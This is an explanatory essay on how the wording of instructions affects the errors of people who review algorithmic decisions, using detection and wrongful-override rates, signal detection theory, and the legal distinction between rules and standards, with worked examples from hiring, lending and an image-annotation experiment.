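# How the design of instructions affects the errors of people who review algorithmic decisions

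## What reviewers of algorithmic decisions do, and what their instructions contain

A reviewer is a person who checks an algorithm's decision or recommendation and can accept it or change it. For example, recruiters review automated rankings of applicants, and content moderators review posts that software has flagged. Reviewers usually work from instructions, which may be a full manual or a few lines posted above a screen. An organisation uses these instructions to define what counts as a wrong decision, inform reviewers about the system, and set out how to check its output and when they may overrule it. The wording of the instructions can affect which mistakes reviewers make.

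### One applicant, from score to decision

In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 participants at the University of Graz, most of them students, played human resources staff filling the post of head of marketing. They had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. Software had given each applicant a score for suitability. The first screen of the dashboard listed the applicants with their scores and a few keywords from each CV. Clicking a name opened a second screen with the applicant's education, work experience and personality traits. From there, participants could open a third screen with the transcript of a chatbot's conversation with the applicant.

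One of the ten applicants has a "Magister", an older Austrian degree roughly equivalent to a master's. The software does not recognise the title, so the applicant's score is too low, and the first screen does not show the error. If the recruiter picks the five highest scores without opening the applicant's page, the applicant is eliminated without anyone having judged the application. A recruiter who opens the page can see the degree, compare it with the printed job description and include the applicant in the five. When a reviewer replaces the algorithm's output with a different decision like this, it is called an override.

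Two other applicants in the same batch have scores that are too high, because each lacks an essential requirement of the job. A hurried recruiter is more likely to come across these errors than the underrated applicant, because recruiters look at high scorers anyway and few look at low scorers.

Employers' practice suggests that this part of the list is a weakness. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, published findings from its dealings with more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of the scores, but in practice looks at the green candidates first, perhaps at some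 amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO frequently saw signs of the same habit among the employers it dealt with. It does not report how many good candidates were rejected this way, so its findings do not show how many wrong decisions the habit causes.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how recruiters work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. A recruiter takes a job from a queue and sees a list of candidates that an algorithm has matched to it, which the recruiter can go through or ignore. The recruiter then searches a database of over 180,000 CVs by hand and contacts the chosen candidates, about 23 per job on average. Jobindex never learns whether an employer hires any of them. It knows only how they respond to the message, and 71% do not respond. Kupfer and colleagues could decide in advance which five applicants were the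 right ones, but Jobindex has no such list, so identifying recruiters' errors there would require another standard.

### Three tasks that look alike

The marketing recruiter makes the decision rather than reviewing one an algorithm has already made. The algorithm's score is advice that the recruiter uses alongside the CV and the job description.

A reviewer has a different task when a bank customer asks for a person to look again at a loan application that a system has refused, because the decision has already been made. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), uses "human intervention" for a review that the affected person requests after a decision, and "human involvement" for a person's part in a decision that is still being formed. When intervening, the reviewer should look at the data the system used and any new evidence the customer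 brings. This reviewer will probably see mostly refusals and few wrong approvals, because people who received a loan they should not have had seldom complain.

The third task takes place before an algorithm has produced any output. Annotators label photographs or texts, often so that developers can train a system on the labels. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) gave 307 annotators an image-labelling task and varied the wording of the instructions and the pay. The earlier experiments on instructions that they list also concern labelling, mostly of text by crowdworkers and more recently of biomedical images.

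Much of the evidence on how to word instructions therefore comes from people who were not reviewing an algorithm. Some of it should still apply to reviewers, because an annotator deciding whether a photograph shows violence needs the same kind of criterion as a moderator deciding whether software was right to flag it, and both can misread it in the same ways. But the annotator doesn't see an algorithm's answer, so a labelling experiment can show that a clearer criterion produces better labels without showing whether it would make a reviewer less likely to accept a wrong score.

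Correcting errors is also only one reason to have a person review algorithmic decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and lists many jobs that such a person may have. Some are there to correct errors or bias, and others to justify the decision, take responsibility for it, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or slow the process down. A person can do several of these jobs well without ever changing an output. The experiments on instructions mostly measure whether reviewers' decisions are correct, so they are a poor guide to whether a reviewer has, for instance, treated a rejected applicant with respect.

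### Automation bias and the two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and healthcare, where people had long worked with automated aids. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and colleagues divide the resulting errors into omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system failed to detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

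Both are missed errors, meaning wrong algorithmic outputs that the reviewer accepts. A recruiter who invites an overrated applicant because of the score makes a commission error. Leaving the holder of the Magister degree at the bottom of the list is closer to an omission, since the software gave no sign of a problem. A driver also misses an error when she follows her navigation app into a street that the council closed yesterday, driving past the sign because the app shows the street as open.

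The opposite mistake is the wrongful override, in which the reviewer changes a correct algorithmic output. The same driver makes one if she distrusts the app when it correctly suggests a detour, and takes her usual road into a traffic jam. In hiring, a recruiter might advance an applicant with a deservedly low score because the covering letter is charming. Recruiters may be rather prone to this. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* reviews earlier research which found that people trust a human expert more than an automated system when a task seems to require human skills, as hiring does. It is unclear whether such distrust leads to more wrongful overrides, because a distrustful recruiter may also catch more real errors.

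Automation bias explains only missed errors, and only some of them. Kupfer and colleagues point out that some people follow bad advice blindly, while others check the relevant information and still follow it. Telling reviewers to check more carefully can help the first group, but the second has already checked and needs a clearer idea of what a good applicant looks like. A recruiter can also show automation bias without making an error, by accepting a correct ranking without reviewing it. Studies that record verification behaviour (pages opened, clicks, time spent) therefore measure something different from studies that count wrong decisions, even when the two are correlated.

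An instruction can also reduce one type of error and increase the other. If a system is nearly always right, a stern warning about it may lead reviewers to change many correct outputs for each wrong one they catch. The net effect depends on how often the system is wrong.

### The four parts of an instruction

What an organisation needs to put into a reviewer's instructions falls into four parts. For the marketing post they might read as follows:

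- Criteria for a correct decision: "Invite only applicants who have a completed degree and have led a team for at least three years."
- Information about the system and about the reviewer's responsibility: "The software misreads some older and foreign degree titles, and you are responsible for the final choice."
- The checking procedure: "Open the education page of every applicant, including those with low scores, before you choose."
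- The authority to override: "You may depart from the ranking without asking anyone, and nobody will hold it against you."

Real instructions tend to combine these. In Kupfer and colleagues' Graz experiment, all participants received the criteria on paper, as a job description. Beyond that, one group read only how the dashboard's three levels work. A second group also read how the software extracts information from applications and compares it with the job requirements, a statement that "errors might occur" with similar systems, and a request to check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that the dashboard does not make the final decision and that European data protection law obliges them to verify its assessment. They also read that they were responsible for the selection and would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

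The second group's text combines information about the system with an order to check. The third group's text combines an order to check with statements about responsibility and a hint of authority. If either group behaves differently from the first, the cause is its text as a whole, and the comparison can't show which sentence mattered. Neither text includes the fact that would have helped most with the Magister case, that the software has trouble with degree titles.

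Regulators' advice covers most of the same points. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised the ICO as recommending that organisations give reviewers an idea of how often the system could be wrong, and that reviewers feel confident they can override it without a penalty. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, adds that reviewers need the discretion to alter a decision and an understanding of the system's limitations, and that they should consider the relevant data in every case because occasional spot checks are not enough. The advice understandably omits the criteria for judging a candidate, since a regulator cannot know what makes a good head of marketing. The employer has to supply them, because a reviewer with full authority but no criteria has little to base an override on.

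### Rules and standards

Whoever writes an instruction also has to choose how much to settle in advance. Legal scholars describe this as a choice between rules and standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a rule as giving "a determinate legal result that follows from one or more triggering facts". A standard states an aim and leaves its application to whoever has to apply it. In the usual example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard. Under the standard, a police officer has to decide what speed would be excessive on that road and in that weather before deciding whether the driver exceeded it.

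In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators judging what they did. He adds that people are more likely to act as a law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. Whoever writes a rule for reviewers does the thinking once, in advance, whereas a standard leaves the reviewer to do it again for each case and the applicant to guess the outcome.

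If a good rule takes ten hours longer to write than a standard but saves a reviewer thirty seconds per case, it makes up for the extra time after 1,200 cases. Recruiters at Jobindex look at about 106 CVs for each job, so they would reach that point within a dozen jobs. The extra hours would be wasted on an unusual post that an employer fills once in ten years.

That sum leaves out mistakes in the rule itself. A rule can cover too much or too little, and its author may not notice until an unusual case turns up. The rule "Reject anyone without a master's degree" is clear, but a reviewer who applied it literally would reject the holder of the Magister degree, as the software did. "Invite applicants with a suitable academic education" would allow a reviewer to avoid that mistake, but two recruiters could then disagree about the same person.

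Organisations can use standards and rules together. Laux and colleagues cite Facebook as an example, but caution that the evidence is anecdotal. Facebook's public Community Standards contain terms that a moderator has to interpret, such as "glorifying violence". Its non-public Implementation Standards give explicit directions for handling graphic images, so they work as rules despite their name. Other parts of an instruction can also take either form. For example, an instruction about checking can be a standard, such as "check all relevant information", or a rule, such as "open the education page of every applicant".

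The legal theory may not entirely fit quick, repetitive work. Lawyers commonly assume that rules save time for the judge who applies them. Laux and colleagues expected that the reverse might hold for annotators, who often decide within seconds, because a detailed rule gives them more to check for each image. An annotator with only a standard may soon work faster by replacing it with a private shortcut, such as treating every picture of a bleeding person as a depiction of violence. But the employer has not seen the shortcut, and other annotators may use different ones.

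## How reviewers' errors are measured

An employer who wants to know whether a rule works better than a standard has to count the errors that reviewers make under each. In every case the algorithm's output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or overrides it, so there are four possible results:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm wrong | Missed error | Corrected error |
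| Algorithm right | Correct output kept | Wrongful override |

Two rates summarise these results. The detection rate, h, is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of the algorithm's correct outputs that the reviewer changes. If software scores 100 applicants and gets 10 of them wrong, a recruiter who corrects 8 of the 10 wrong scores and changes 9 of the 90 correct ones has h = 80% and f = 10%.

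Neither the detection rate nor the rate of wrongful overrides means much alone, because a recruiter can get a perfect detection rate by overriding everything or avoid wrongful overrides by accepting everything. A reviewer who rejects everything would get full marks on a test that contains only wrong outputs.

### When review reduces errors

Let e be the algorithm's error rate, the share of all its outputs that are wrong. After review, some wrong decisions remain because the reviewer missed them, and these make up e(1 − h) of all cases. Others are new, because the reviewer changed a correct output, and these make up (1 − e)f. Together they give:

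final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

This applies to yes-or-no decisions, where replacing a wrong answer always produces the right one. A moderator who sorts posts into six categories can replace one wrong category with another, so in that case h should count only the overrides that result in the right category.

Review helps if the final error rate is lower than e. Writing that as e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f < e and cancelling e on both sides leaves (1 − e)f < eh, or:

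h/f > (1 − e)/e

A reviewer improves the decisions overall only if the detection rate divided by the wrongful override rate is greater than the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. If the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, that number is nine, so the detection rate has to be more than nine times the wrongful override rate. If the algorithm is wrong in 1% of cases, the detection rate has to be more than 99 times the wrongful override rate. Even a reviewer who catches every error would then make the decisions worse overall by changing slightly more than 1% of the correct outputs.

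Suppose that a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers check all of them, first under the bank's usual instruction and then under a new one that tells them to be more suspicious. The figures are invented:

| | No review | Usual instruction | "Be more suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (h) | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Wrongful override rate (f) | 0% | 5% | 13% |
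| Missed errors | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Wrongful overrides | 0 | 45 | 117 |
| Final errors | 100 | 95 | 147 |

Under the usual instruction, h/f is 10, just above the required nine, and review reduces the total number of errors by five. Under the new instruction, reviewers catch 20 more errors but also change 72 more correct decisions, so the bank ends up with 147 errors, compared with 100 without review. A manager who tracked only the detection rate would see it rise from 50% to 70% and might conclude that the new instruction was a success.

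The suspicious instruction could be a good one if the algorithm were worse. If the algorithm were wrong in 40% of cases and reviewers' h and f stayed the same, the usual instruction would leave 230 errors and the suspicious one 198. The two instructions leave the same number of errors when the algorithm is wrong in about 29% of cases. In practice, h and f may change with the algorithm's error rate, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

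The calculation also treats both errors as equally bad. If the bank thinks a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrongful override, the suspicious instruction is slightly better even at a 10% error rate (the break-even is 3.6 times). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a plain count of errors is only a first approximation. It also describes a more demanding aim than catching errors, called synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The condition above compares review only with the algorithm, so to establish synergy the bank would also have to measure how well its reviewers decide without seeing the software's answer.

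### Sensitivity and criterion

When the instruction changed, the bank's reviewers became more willing to override decisions, but no better or worse at telling wrong decisions from right ones. Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. In Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, the signal is an error in the algorithm's output.

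Each output strikes a reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the basic version of signal detection theory, the levels of suspicion in each group form a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the means of the two curves, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell the groups apart. The criterion (c) is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer overrides it.

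Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. In the notation used here they are:

d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

c = −½[Z(h) + Z(f)]

Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(5%) is about −1.645. Under the bank's usual instruction, d′ is 0 + 1.645, or about 1.65. Under the suspicious instruction, Z(70%) is 0.52 and Z(13%) is −1.13, which also gives a d′ of about 1.65. The criterion fell from 0.82 to 0.30, which means reviewers needed less evidence of an error before they overrode the software.

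Making reviewers more suspicious was the wrong aim. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common errors are, how sensitive the reviewer is, and the costs and benefits of each result. With a d′ of 1.65, errors in 10% of outputs and equal costs, the best criterion has reviewers override only about 30% of the wrong decisions and 1.5% of the correct ones. In 1,000 decisions, that would leave about 70 missed errors and 14 wrongful overrides, 84 in all. No other criterion gives fewer errors at that sensitivity, although overriding so few decisions looks like lazy reviewing. Reviewers would have to recognise errors better to get far below 84. If they caught 80% while still changing only 5% of the correct decisions, 65 errors would remain.

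According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person who works with a yes-or-no classifier should use two criteria, one for each answer the system can give. If the bank's software is wrong in 2% of its approvals and 25% of its refusals, a reviewer should need much stronger evidence to overturn an approval than a refusal. The instruction "Be more suspicious" suits neither approvals nor refusals well, because it doesn't specify which are more likely to be wrong.

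The distinction between sensitivity and criterion suggests how different instructions will affect reviewers. A general warning that the software makes mistakes should mainly move the criterion, because it doesn't indicate which outputs are wrong. The sentence "the software misreads some older and foreign degree titles" should raise sensitivity, because it gives the recruiter something to look for. But a general warning might also raise sensitivity by making people read more carefully and so recognise more errors. A study has to measure both h and f to distinguish these effects.

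Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either quantity. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, which makes the approach broader but harder to apply. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) reports that discrimination researchers have often used the theory as a way of thinking, speculating about the two quantities without estimating them. It describes its own estimates as a first step.

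Sensitivity and criterion can diverge much more than in the bank example. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, audit another assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, a review on display always revealed the problem. All five models had the same instruction, which warned that the assistant is sometimes wrong and told them to verify its claims. The researchers varied how much detail the assistant attached about its own checking.

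The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the account was. But in the most susceptible model, the wrongful override rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. Even if that model caught every error, it would reduce the total number of errors only if more than 37% of the recommendations were wrong at the 58% override rate, or more than 49% at the 96% rate. The override rate barely changed in two of the five models. The experiment can't show how people would respond to such accounts, but the detection rate alone would be just as misleading a measure of human reviewers.

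A low detection rate may have little to do with the reviewer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect, and that systems should provide cues such as indicators of uncertainty. Better-worded instructions are unlikely to help if nothing in a patient's file indicates that the output is wrong.

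### What other measures can hide

Many studies report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, instead of these quantities. In the bank example, accuracy is 90% without review and 90.5% with the usual instruction. The two figures are almost the same even though the reviewers corrected 50 errors and introduced 45.

Benk and Miller also found a difference that overall accuracy did not show, in an experiment with 290 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others received tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. However, participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme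 was present. The criterion, c, was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation than with no help.

Benk and Miller count a "hit" when a participant correctly finds a theme, whereas h counts wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrected. Their result therefore shows that recommendations can change the mix of errors while accuracy stays similar, but it doesn't give a rate of missed AI errors. They call the shift a "hidden bias", which may be too harsh, because people without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and a somewhat lower threshold is not necessarily worse. They varied the interface, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the wording would have the same effect.

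Measures of reliance show how often people follow the algorithm. Organisations can collect them easily, because software can log every override even when nobody knows the right answer. The bank's reviewers override 95 of 1,000 decisions under the usual instruction. A reviewer who reversed 95 decisions at random would have the same override rate, but would leave about 176 errors, compared with the 95 that the bank's reviewers leave. An override rate close to zero is a reason to investigate, but it could mean either that reviewers are inattentive or that the algorithm is very good.

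Researchers have tried to fix this by measuring "appropriate reliance", but they define it in different ways. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, give three examples. In some studies, it means agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, which comes close to a high h and a low f. In others, it means rating trust higher when the model is correct. A third definition is choosing the better of the human and the AI prediction to bet on in a future task. Two studies could therefore both report that an instruction improved appropriate reliance when they had measured different things.

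Decision time is an even less direct measure of correctness. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants given a plain recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds per decision, and those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. A slow reviewer may be reading carefully or may be confused by the instructions.

Other verification behaviour, such as which pages a reviewer opens, can show that a recruiter never saw the applicant's Magister degree, but not whether a recruiter who opened the applicant's page understood it. In the Graz recruitment experiment, more checking did not consistently go with better choices. Asking for reasons partly addresses this problem, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation for a mistaken reason would otherwise be scored as correct. Chen and colleagues recorded whether a model that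 rejected a wrong recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation broke, and the model did so in 98% of those cases.

The reviewer's own opinion of the result can also mislead. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict American high school students' percentiles in a national maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of the others. Participants made 20 predictions from short profiles, each with a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles for the same student.

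For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became the prediction. The other 184 could adjust it, and did so 63% of the time. Those who could adjust it reported more confidence in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their predictions were slightly less accurate. They were an average of 18.0 percentiles away from the student's actual result, compared with 17.4 for the unadjusted ones (p = 0.04). This comparison combines recommendations from both sources.

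Nearly every recommendation here is a little wrong, and an adjustment can improve or worsen it by any amount, so the formula for yes-or-no decisions does not apply. Sele and Chugunova instead looked at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

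The participants had only the nine facts about each student that the model had also used. A recommendation was badly wrong when a student did far better or worse than those facts would suggest, and the participants had no other information to help them recognise such a student. The experiment is good evidence that permission to adjust does not improve decisions when the reviewer knows no more than the algorithm. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who can read a covering letter or telephone the applicant. It also did not test different instructions on how to adjust, so it cannot show whether better instructions would have helped.

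### Choosing the reference answer

To calculate h, f or e, someone must first decide which outputs were right. The reference answer is the answer that a study or an organisation treats as correct. It may come from a later event, from experts, or from a rule the researchers wrote.

Later events seem to be the most objective evidence of errors, but they are often missing for one type of decision. A bank finds out whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, so it can count bad approvals but can't directly count bad refusals. Jobindex doesn't learn about hires at all. Experts can judge every case, but they may disagree with one another, and they may share the algorithm's mistakes if they have seen its score first.

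Langer and colleagues point out that to measure how well people detect unfair outputs, one must also choose a standard of fairness. One employer may call a ranking unfair if a man and a woman with the same qualifications receive different scores, while another may look at whether men and women have the same chance of an invitation overall. A recruiter who moves an applicant up the list could be correcting an error by the second standard but wrongly overriding the ranking by the first.

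Mistakes in the reference answers can also make review look less useful than it is, which could lead an organisation that relies on them to abolish a review that works. Under the bank's usual instruction, reviewers overrode 45 of the 900 decisions that the bank scored as correct. If 20 of those 900 were really wrong and the reviewers caught half of them, as they did with the other errors, ten of the 45 overrides would be corrections. The algorithm would have made 120 errors instead of 100, and the number after review would still be 95, so review would have removed 25 errors instead of five.

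The same difficulty arises in labelling experiments. Laux and colleagues, for instance, had annotators judge photographs of building entrances, and one can dispute which answers should have counted as correct.

### What reviewers need to know before a decision counts as an error

A decision can be sound even if it differs from a reference answer that everyone accepts. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. If the forecast gave a high chance of rain, taking one was sensible even if the day stayed dry. They argue that researchers should compare the choice with the best one available given the information people had, rather than score it directly against the weather that followed.

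Researchers can therefore call participants' decisions flawed only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational agent to work out the best decision. Participants need to know what might be true, what they can choose, and how the researchers will score each choice. They also need enough information to estimate how likely each possibility is, given what they see on the screen.

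In one of their examples of a flawed study, participants decide whether to book flights, and an AI system predicts which flights will be late. The researchers tell participants that the system is 80% accurate and show its confidence in each prediction, but don't tell them how often flights are late. It's also unclear whether the confidence figure describes how reliable the system is for flights of this kind or how reliable this particular prediction is. A rational agent couldn't work out from this information when to follow the AI. Yet if one group follows wrong predictions more often, the researchers may report that it relied on the AI too much.

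Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on decisions with AI support, published between 2018 and 2021. Their requirement applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information in at least one of the groups they compared. For another four, the published description did not give enough detail to tell. Newer experiments may do better, but much of the research people cite on over-reliance on AI comes from this period.

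They also list where a decision can go wrong once the problem is clear. A recruiter, for example, may have a wrong idea of how often the software errs, misread the applicant's page, or give too little weight to what it contains. The recruiter may also draw the right conclusion and still choose badly, perhaps from tiredness. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all of these errors, so any test for automation bias also tests whether people understood their instructions.

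The requirement may be too strict for people who already have the relevant knowledge, such as an experienced loan officer who knows how often customers default. Hullman and colleagues argue, however, that a study relying on such knowledge also scores participants on how closely their beliefs match the researchers'. This is a serious problem with participants recruited online. It is less serious in a bank, provided the bank has trained its officers and checked what they know.

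Experiments on instructions are still useful under this requirement. If researchers randomly assign people to two wordings and one group gives more answers that match the reference, the wording caused the difference, which is what someone designing instructions needs to know. The researchers can't conclude that people in the other group were careless or biased, because that group may never have learned what the researchers wanted.

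Reviewers at work are often in the same position as those participants. For example, the sample instructions for the marketing post omit how often the software is wrong and whether rejecting a good applicant is worse than inviting a weak one. The best level of suspicion depends on both, as the bank example showed. Two conscientious and equally able reviewers could read the same instructions, settle on different levels of suspicion, and make 95 and 147 errors. An employer that told them neither fact has little reason to blame the reviewer who made more errors.

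Vague criteria cause the same problem in a single case. Hullman and colleagues cite crowdsourcing research that found workers can often read a task in several plausible ways, while the client, when checking quality, accepts and pays for only one. A recruiter told to invite people with "a suitable academic education" might reject a candidate with a Magister degree because the job description says "master's". If the employer records this as a missed error and sends the recruiter on a course about automation bias, the next recruiter may well do the same, because the instruction still doesn't specify whether a Magister counts.

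## Criteria written as rules or as standards

A rule would settle the question of the Magister in advance, while a standard would leave it to the reviewer. Laux and colleagues compared rules with standards in data annotation, and knew of no earlier experiment that had done so. Their participants labelled photographs. Neither they nor the participants in the other main experiments on how to word a criterion reviewed an algorithm's output.

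### An experiment with building entrances

The 307 participants came from Europe and North America and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About a quarter had annotated data before. They all saw the same 100 photographs of building entrances in random order and labelled each entrance as barrier-free or not for a person in a wheelchair. One of the researchers had chosen the photographs because they clearly showed features such as steps, ramps and handrails, and had labelled half the entrances barrier-free.

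The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout:

- The standard required entrances to be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".
- The rules allowed no steps, but accepted a doorstep or kerb up to 2 cm high. Participants could judge the height by eye, by asking themselves whether they saw a stair or a mere doorstep. Ramps had to be easy to use and safe, and they had to have a handrail.
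- The incomplete rules also allowed no steps, but accepted a small doorstep or kerb "if technically necessary". Ramps had to be easy to use and safe. This version gave no height and did not mention handrails.

The incomplete version imitates the instructions of an organisation that lacks the time or information to write full rules. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten answers that the researchers picked at random were correct.

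| Instruction | Correct labels | Errors per 100 images | Images participants had trouble with | Said the instruction "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 85.6% | 14.4 | 14 | 56% |
| Incomplete rules | 77% | 23 | 16 | 40% |
| Standard | 74.9% | 25.1 | 18 | 43% |

Participants got 25.1% of the labels wrong under the standard and 14.4% under the rules, a reduction in errors of about 43%. The paper reports a 14% improvement, but that figure is the relative gain in accuracy (from 74.9% to 85.6%), not the reduction in errors.

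The paper also reports a regression that controls for time spent, perceived difficulty, age, education and experience. In this regression, accuracy was 10.0 percentage points higher with rules than with the standard. The paper misinterprets the coefficient for time, however, when it claims that 1% more time raises accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. The regression uses accuracy in percentages but the logarithm of time. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a coefficient of 3.8 means that participants who took twice as long were about 2.6 percentage points more accurate.

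Participants took 2.95 seconds per image with the rules and 2.56 with the standard. Over 100 images, the rules added 39 seconds and led to about eleven fewer errors, which is less than four seconds for each error avoided. This excludes the time needed to write the rules, which the researchers did not measure. The incomplete rules took about as long to apply as the full rules, but in the regression, participants who used them were only 1.7 points more accurate than those with the standard, a difference that could be due to chance.

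These figures come from an August 2024 working paper. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) argued in a peer-reviewed commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance*, that AI developers have an economic reason to invest in clearer instructions and higher pay for annotators.

### Where the gain arose

Most of the improvement was on entrances with barriers. Participants labelled 60% of these correctly under the standard and 76% under the rules. Because half of the photographs showed barriers, the overall averages imply that accuracy on barrier-free entrances rose only from about 90% to about 95%. In the paper's regression, the effect of rules is fifteen times as large for entrances with barriers as for those without, but these averages suggest that it was about three times as large.

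Signal detection theory separates how well participants told the two kinds of entrance apart (sensitivity, or d′) from how strict they were (the criterion). With a barrier as the signal, these rough percentages give a sensitivity of about 1.5 under the standard and 2.4 under the rules, while the criterion was almost the same (0.51 and 0.47). The rules therefore made participants better at telling the entrances apart, whereas the bank's instruction to "be more suspicious" only made reviewers stricter.

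Only the full rules mentioned handrails. Someone with the standard could look at a gentle ramp without a handrail and reasonably conclude that a wheelchair user could get up it alone, but the reference answer was "not barrier-free". Participants with the incomplete rules, which also omitted handrails, were no better at recognising barriers than those with the standard. Laux and colleagues suggest that the omission of handrails explains this. They are probably right, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. The full rules also gave a usable test for doorsteps, whereas nobody can tell from a photograph whether a doorstep was "technically necessary".

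Participants became faster and more accurate with practice on the photographs, but they improved mainly on the barrier-free entrances.

The bonus also did little to improve accuracy. Participants who could earn one spent 27% longer on each image (3.14 seconds compared with 2.47) but were only slightly more accurate (80.1% compared with 78.2%). Among the three instruction groups, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only in the group given rules. In that group, participants who could earn the bonus were 86.7% accurate according to the paper's text, or 87.5% according to its abstract. The group's overall average was 85.6%, which implies about 84.5% for those without the bonus. Spending longer was also associated with higher accuracy under the rules, but not under the other two instructions.

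One explanation is that extra effort helps only people who know what to look for. An annotator who doesn't know that handrails matter can study a ramp for a long time without getting closer to the expected answer. This seems plausible, but a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the others does not prove that the bonus worked differently across the groups.

The bonus was also expensive, costing up to £3 per person for about two fewer errors in 100 images. Laux and colleagues put it at two-thirds of base pay, which fits only one of the paper's two base rates (£4.50, not £6). Many participants could earn the bonus without improving, because those who labelled 75% of the images correctly already had about a 53% chance of getting at least eight out of ten.

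### The rules also produced the reference answers

The researcher produced the reference answers by labelling the photographs with the same rules that one group later saw on screen. The other two groups had to guess some of those rules. If wheelchair users had tried each entrance and supplied the reference answers, the group given the standard might have done much better.

The rules' advantage of 16 percentage points on the 50 entrances with barriers amounts to eight photographs, so a few photographs could change the result. Eight of the ramps might have lacked a handrail but been easy for a wheelchair user to manage. If everyone with the standard accepted these ramps and everyone with the rules rejected them, they would account for the whole difference, even though nobody with the standard had misjudged whether a wheelchair user could get in. The paper reports accuracy separately for entrances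 with and without barriers, but not by type of barrier, so readers can't check how many photographs were like this.

Laux and colleagues raise this objection and give three replies. One is that participants given the rules still made errors. This shows that the task was not trivial even for people who could see the marking scheme, but it doesn't show that participants given the standard really made more errors.

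They also argue that different interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. This is a better reply, because an organisation that has settled on a definition needs labels that follow it, even if other labels would also be sensible. But it narrows the finding, because the experiment then shows that people apply an organisation's definition more accurately when the organisation tells them what it is. That is less surprising, though still useful to an employer that has not written its definition down.

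Finally, they reply that they took the rules from German building codes and that most of the buildings are in Germany. The reference answers are therefore not arbitrary. However, a building code may require more than a particular wheelchair user needs, so an entrance can fail the code and still be "accessible without help".

To check the labels, two of the researchers also labeled 20 of the images, and they agreed on all of them. With so few images, they could still disagree on as many as 14% of the full set. If both used the rules, their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not whether the rules identify the entrances that wheelchair users can enter.

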